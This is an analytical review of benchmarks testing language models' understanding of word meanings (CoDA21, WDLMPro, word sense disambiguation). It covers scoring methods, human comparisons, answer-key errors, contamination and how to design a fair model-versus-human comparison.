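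*Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "San Francisco". GPT-2 assigns the name a log probability of −8.7, of which −7.7 is for "San". RoBERTa's score is −1.0, with almost nothing for "San", because it has "Francisco" as context when it predicts "San". "Francisco" is about equally predictable after "San" for both models, so the difference comes from the first word. A preceding sentence about California could have helped GPT-2 predict "San" a great deal, but could hardly have helped RoBERTa.

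The method works well for other purposes. Salazar and colleagues used it to choose the grammatical sentence from pairs that mostly differed in a single word, and RoBERTa-large was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-2. Such a test depends on nearby words. In CoDA21 the definition stays the same while the sentence before it changes, so nearby words don't help.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this scoring method inflates the scores of words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "souvenir", because the visible pieces help the model predict the hidden one. They recommend also hiding the pieces that come after the one being predicted. The inflation should largely cancel in CoDA21, since a definition containing "souvenir" would get the bonus with every sentence. But the visible pieces would also make the score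 depend less on the sentence, and that effect would not cancel.

Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, went further and hid two extra tokens to the right of each predicted one. A DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored mainly this way and given one worked example per task, averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, against 68.9 for the largest GPT-3. A masked model can evidently do well without fine-tuning if the scoring method suits it. This DeBERTa model is larger than RoBERTa-large and has a different design, so the result doesn't show how much RoBERTa would gain on CoDA21.

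Mpnet matched GPT-2 xl when judged by vector similarity, although its underlying network is far smaller and closer to BERT than to GPT-2. Extra training on sentence similarity accounts for some of this. Even so, the result is another sign that CoDA21's low scores for BERT and RoBERTa are weak evidence of how well these models understood the sentences.

### The human test

Two doctoral students in language processing, both proficient but not native speakers of English, solved 20 groups drawn at random from the clean-easy nouns. Their accuracy averaged 0.86, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2 xl and 0.51 for mpnet on the same groups. In a group of seven, that is about six correct pairs for the students and three and a half for the best model. The students may have been sure of fewer than six, because someone who knows five pairs and guesses the other two will get six right on average.

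Unlike the human comparison in WDLMPro, which showed no clear difference, this gap is too large to put down to chance. The most cautious assumption is that a group is always entirely right or entirely wrong, so that the test amounts to only 20 questions. The standard error of the difference between the people and GPT-2 xl is then

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 20 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 20) ≈ 0.136

The gap of 0.38 is 2.8 times the estimated error. Each group contains several partly independent pairs, so the true error is smaller. The students' command of English may also have lowered their scores, in which case the gap would be wider with native speakers.

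However, the result covers only the easy nouns. Senel and colleagues designed the groups so that people could solve them, but they report no human scores for verbs or hard groups. One hard group consists of eight kinds of idea and includes the sentence "This was Madden's ___; the police chief shook his head over it". The hidden word is "suggestion", but the group's definition of a plan, "a series of steps to be carried out", fits just as well. People would have to settle such cases by elimination and might well score far below 0.86.

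People and models also did the task under different conditions. The students could see all the sentences and definitions at once, so they could start with the obvious pairs, compare the definitions of dust and soil, and change their minds. GPT-2 xl processed one sentence with one definition at a time, and the search program then did the elimination using only the match scores. Part of the gap may reflect this procedure rather than the model's understanding of the text. A fairer comparison would put the whole question in the prompt and ask for an answer, though GPT-2 was poor at following instructions and would probably have done no better.

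### The claim about multi-step reasoning

Mpnet only measures similarity, yet it did as well as GPT-2 xl. Senel and colleagues therefore also argue that state-of-the-art language models fail at the complex, multi-step reasoning that CoDA21 requires.

The comparison suggests that GPT-2 xl got little from these texts beyond general similarity of topic. But two models can have the same accuracy and get different pairs right, and the paper doesn't report how much their answers overlapped. It also doesn't separate the pairs that need reasoning from those that don't. Matching dust and soil requires inferring what is dry and what is moist, whereas "playing ___" only requires knowing that people play cards. If GPT-2 xl had failed mainly on the pairs that need reasoning, the case that it lacks reasoning would be much stronger.

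The test also didn't let GPT-2 xl reason in steps. The model had to assign a probability to a finished definition without first writing out that the clouds must be dry and the bees' material moist. GPT-2 may well have been incapable of this, but a low match score doesn't show whether a model was unable to reason or had no chance to. The broader claim about state-of-the-art models goes further than the evidence, since the largest language model in the test had only 1.5 billion parameters.

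## Evidence since 2022 on the gap between models and people

Running WDLMPro and CoDA21 on larger models would test these claims directly. No scores for a model newer than GPT-2 have turned up for either benchmark, though a paper that used one of them in passing would be easy to miss.

One obstacle to rerunning both benchmarks is that scoring requires the probability a model gives to a particular text, which some companies don't release. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) avoided probabilities for this reason and had each model write out its answer. The same method could work for WDLMPro, where a model could read all eleven definitions in the "beckon" group and pick one.

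### Şenel's dissertation

Şenel's dissertation, submitted in June 2024 and defended in February 2025, reprints both papers. Its introduction describes GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 but gives no scores for them on either benchmark. Llama 3 can be downloaded, so he could have tested it even with the original scoring method. He did test recent instruction-following models on his Turkic-language benchmark.

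According to the abstract, both benchmarks reveal significant gaps between models and human understanding. CoDA21's result on easy nouns fits that claim, but in the human test of WDLMPro, Senel and Schütze found the best models comparable to people.

GPT-2 xl scored about the same in both human tests, so the gap between the model and people is wider on CoDA21 because people scored higher there. This is probably because the words were more common and people could work by elimination.

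Şenel writes in his section on future work that models "saturate existing benchmarks quickly", which makes their true abilities hard to assess. This could apply to his own benchmarks, since the newest language model tested on them dates from 2019.

### Choosing between senses of one word

The closest recent evidence comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Domenico Meconi and colleagues gave models a sentence, a word in it and WordNet's definitions of that word. In one example, the word is "building" in a sentence about parts of a building cracking overhead. The four definitions include a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, and the occupants of a building.

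GPT-4o did best of the 16 models tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o when given no worked examples and for ConSeC, an older system built for this task.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o | ConSeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,917 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| Hard | 476 | 45.6 | 7.4 |
| 42 subject areas | 370 | 76.8 | 56.6 |
| Newly labelled news sentences | 5,549 | 84.3 | 82.2 |

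Always choosing a word's most common sense scores 65.2% on the standard set. The hard set consists of questions that earlier specialised systems got wrong, so ConSeC's low score there is largely due to how the set was chosen.

This test differs from both of Senel's. The model sees the word, unlike in CoDA21, and a sentence using it, unlike in WDLMPro. More importantly, the options are all senses of one word. A model can know that "building" means a structure in a given sentence without knowing how a building differs from other structures. Sister terms test that second kind of knowledge.

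To compare GPT-4o with a person, Meconi and colleagues had an expert in word meaning answer a random 400 of the standard questions. The expert got 91.25% right and GPT-4o 82.5%. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the 8.75-point gap is too large to be chance. However, the comparison is with only one person, who is a specialist rather than an average speaker.

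A second expert then sorted the errors without knowing who had made them. Of GPT-4o's 70 errors, 25 were serious and 45 were borderline cases that came from WordNet's fine distinctions. The first expert made 35 errors, only two of them serious. Not counting borderline errors would raise GPT-4o's score to 93.75% and the first expert's to 99.5%. That narrows the gap to under six points, but GPT-4o made twelve times as many serious errors. In one of these, it took "started to cross the street" to mean a sudden movement of surprise.

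### Explaining words freely

Meconi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to explain words freely, without a list of options. An expert judged 96% of GPT-4o's explanations on the standard set to be good, and almost the same share of Llama's. Llama had the highest score, 98%, on the news sentences. On the set from 42 subject areas, GPT-4o scored 97.3% and Llama 83.8%, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of just 37 words, in which the difference would be five answers.

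There are no human scores to compare with these, because nobody asked people to write explanations for the same judge. The judging was also more lenient than WDLMPro's scoring, since "signalling to someone to come closer" would probably pass as an explanation of "beckon" even though it doesn't mention the hands.

Another task tested whether the models could use a word sense as well as describe it, by asking them to write three new sentences with the word in the same meaning. GPT-4o succeeded on 93% of the standard items, but about a third of its answers overall included a sentence that closely followed the pattern of the original. In one failed answer, it was given "ringers" in the sense of people who ring church bells and wrote about chess grandmasters.

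### Newer models and corrected answers

By 2026, newer models had closed most of the gap between GPT-4o (released in 2024) and the expert. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on a revised version of the standard set. Most of the team work at Glite, a company that makes a dictionary for language learners. Against the labels Meconi and colleagues had used, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.1%, about the same as the expert's 91.25%.

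The comparison is rough because the newer models had more surrounding text than GPT-4o, plus synonyms and example sentences for each sense. Philippov and colleagues also left out 56 questions with no defensible answer, which could have raised the scores by about a point.

Their main finding was that many of the remaining errors were in the answer key. They picked out 363 questions on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the official answer, and three professional lexicographers answered these independently. Where two of the three agreed on a sense, it became the new answer, which changed 211 labels. One sentence was about companies buying stakes in auctioned "fields", and the old answer was the sense for enclosed farmland. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields, as did GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Fable 5.

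On the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. These scores don't show that the models had overtaken the expert, because nobody rescored the expert's answers on the corrected labels. Someone who gave the corrected answer every time would have scored only 95.7% on the original labels, so the expert's 91.25% is probably too low as well.

The correction method favours language models to some extent. A label could change only if GPT-5.5 disagreed with it, so wrong labels that GPT-5.5 agreed with stayed in place. But the gains don't just reflect GPT-5.5's own tendencies, because Claude Fable 5, which came out after the questions had been selected, gained 3.3 points from the corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

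### Comparing models with lexicographers

The three lexicographers also provide a better human comparison than a single expert. Of the 307 disputed questions left after the removals, the lexicographers matched the new key on about 80% on average, and GPT-5.5 matched it on 66%. But the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5 because the lexicographers' votes set the key.

Philippov and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often pairs of judges agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

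κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. They calculated it for WordNet's original senses and again after merging senses with nearly the same meaning. The models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

| Who is compared | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
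|---|---|---|
| Lexicographers with each other | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Models with lexicographers | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Models with each other | 0.788 | 0.932 |

On WordNet's own senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed among themselves, and the difference was statistically significant. When senses were merged, the difference was no longer significant, with either Glite's own groups or three public groupings.

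So a small gap remains on fine distinctions, where experts often disagree too. All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense on only 35.5% of the 363 questions. The 2026 results on Word-in-Context showed a similar pattern.

Philippov and colleagues point out that models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so the high agreement between models is not evidence that they are right. For the phrase "negotiation text", all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. The lexicographers also answered only the disputed questions, which are about 7% of the test.

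### Errors in CoDA21's source

CoDA21 takes its sentences and their correct senses from SemCor, and the same work raises a question about those senses. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor's 226,036 training examples, and it chose a different sense for 21% of them overall and 30% of the verbs. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B disagreed with SemCor at nearly the same rates.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that SemCor is wrong. But three older systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels each improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on a separate test that people had labelled years earlier. This would be surprising if the new labels were no better than SemCor's.

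Many such errors would do little harm in CoDA21. The two disputed definitions of "restrict", for example, are placing restrictions on something and placing limits on it, and either would probably fit the sentence better than the definitions of the other words in the group. An error like the one with "fields" could make a question unanswerable, which would lower the scores of both people and models. Nobody seems to have checked how many of CoDA21's questions have this problem.

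### Models that may have read the answers

Contamination, where a model's training text includes the test or its answers, is a further problem for any rerun. WordNet and SemCor are public, and Senel and his co-authors put the two benchmarks online. A newer model's training text may include the definition "signal with the hands or nod" next to "beckon" many times.

Memorisation would affect the two benchmarks differently. WDLMPro tests dictionary knowledge, so it is partly meant to reward remembering definitions. But a model could recognise a definition's wording without being able to tell beckoning from winking in practice. In CoDA21, a model that remembers the original sentence can fill in the hidden word without inferring it from context.

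*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* tested for contamination with news sentences whose labels were new, so a model could not have memorised them. GPT-4o scored two points higher on these than on the standard set. ConSeC's score fell slightly, from 83.0% to 82.2%, which suggests that the new set was not easier. If memorised labels had inflated GPT-4o's score on the standard set, its score should have fallen relative to ConSeC's on the new one. It rose instead, which is good evidence that memorised labels did not inflate its standard score. The comparison does not measure how much familiarity with WordNet's definitions helped, since both sets use them.

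Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on new words in *NewTerm*. They collected terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries had added in 2022 and 2023, and selected 300 from each year. These included "Ziziphian", for an inability to see the good in others, and "tall relative", for an influential patron.

One of the three tasks in the new-term benchmark resembles a mixture of WDLMPro and CoDA21. The model fills a gap in a sentence by choosing between the new term and others with similar meanings. In the second task, the model identifies the likely cause or effect of an event described with the new term, and in the third it judges whether a sentence containing the term is plausible. Across more than 20 models, not understanding the new term lowered accuracy by over 20%. Models with more recent training data knew some of the terms but did no better on terms that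 appeared even later.

The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and Deng and colleagues chose terms whose meaning GPT-4 could not easily guess from the spelling. They also gave their human annotators the definitions, so the results don't show how well people would do with terms they didn't know. Someone who had never seen "tall relative" might well do badly too.

### Designing a sound comparison

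A rerun of CoDA21 could use newly written sentences to avoid memorised ones, and have several people check the answers. A rerun of WDLMPro could reword the definitions, which would avoid memorised text and remove giveaways such as "signal by winking". People and models would then need to answer the same questions with the same information.

The order of the options also affects scores. WordNet lists a word's senses roughly from most to least common, which helps any model that tends to pick early options. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, the average score across models fell from 76.5% to 74.7%, and the smallest model's score fell from 56.3% to 40.4%. Scores differed by about five points between the best and worst wordings of the instructions. A fair test would shuffle the options and use separate questions to settle the wording beforehand.

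It would also need far more than the 20 questions per task in Senel's human tests. The 400 questions that the expert answered were enough to establish a gap of nearly nine points. But answering 400 WDLMPro questions with their full groups would require reading about 20,000 definitions, which may be why Senel and Schütze tested people only on small groups. Keeping only the correct definition and its nine closest alternatives would cut this to 4,000. Several ordinary speakers, several lexicographers and the models could then all answer the same reduced questions.
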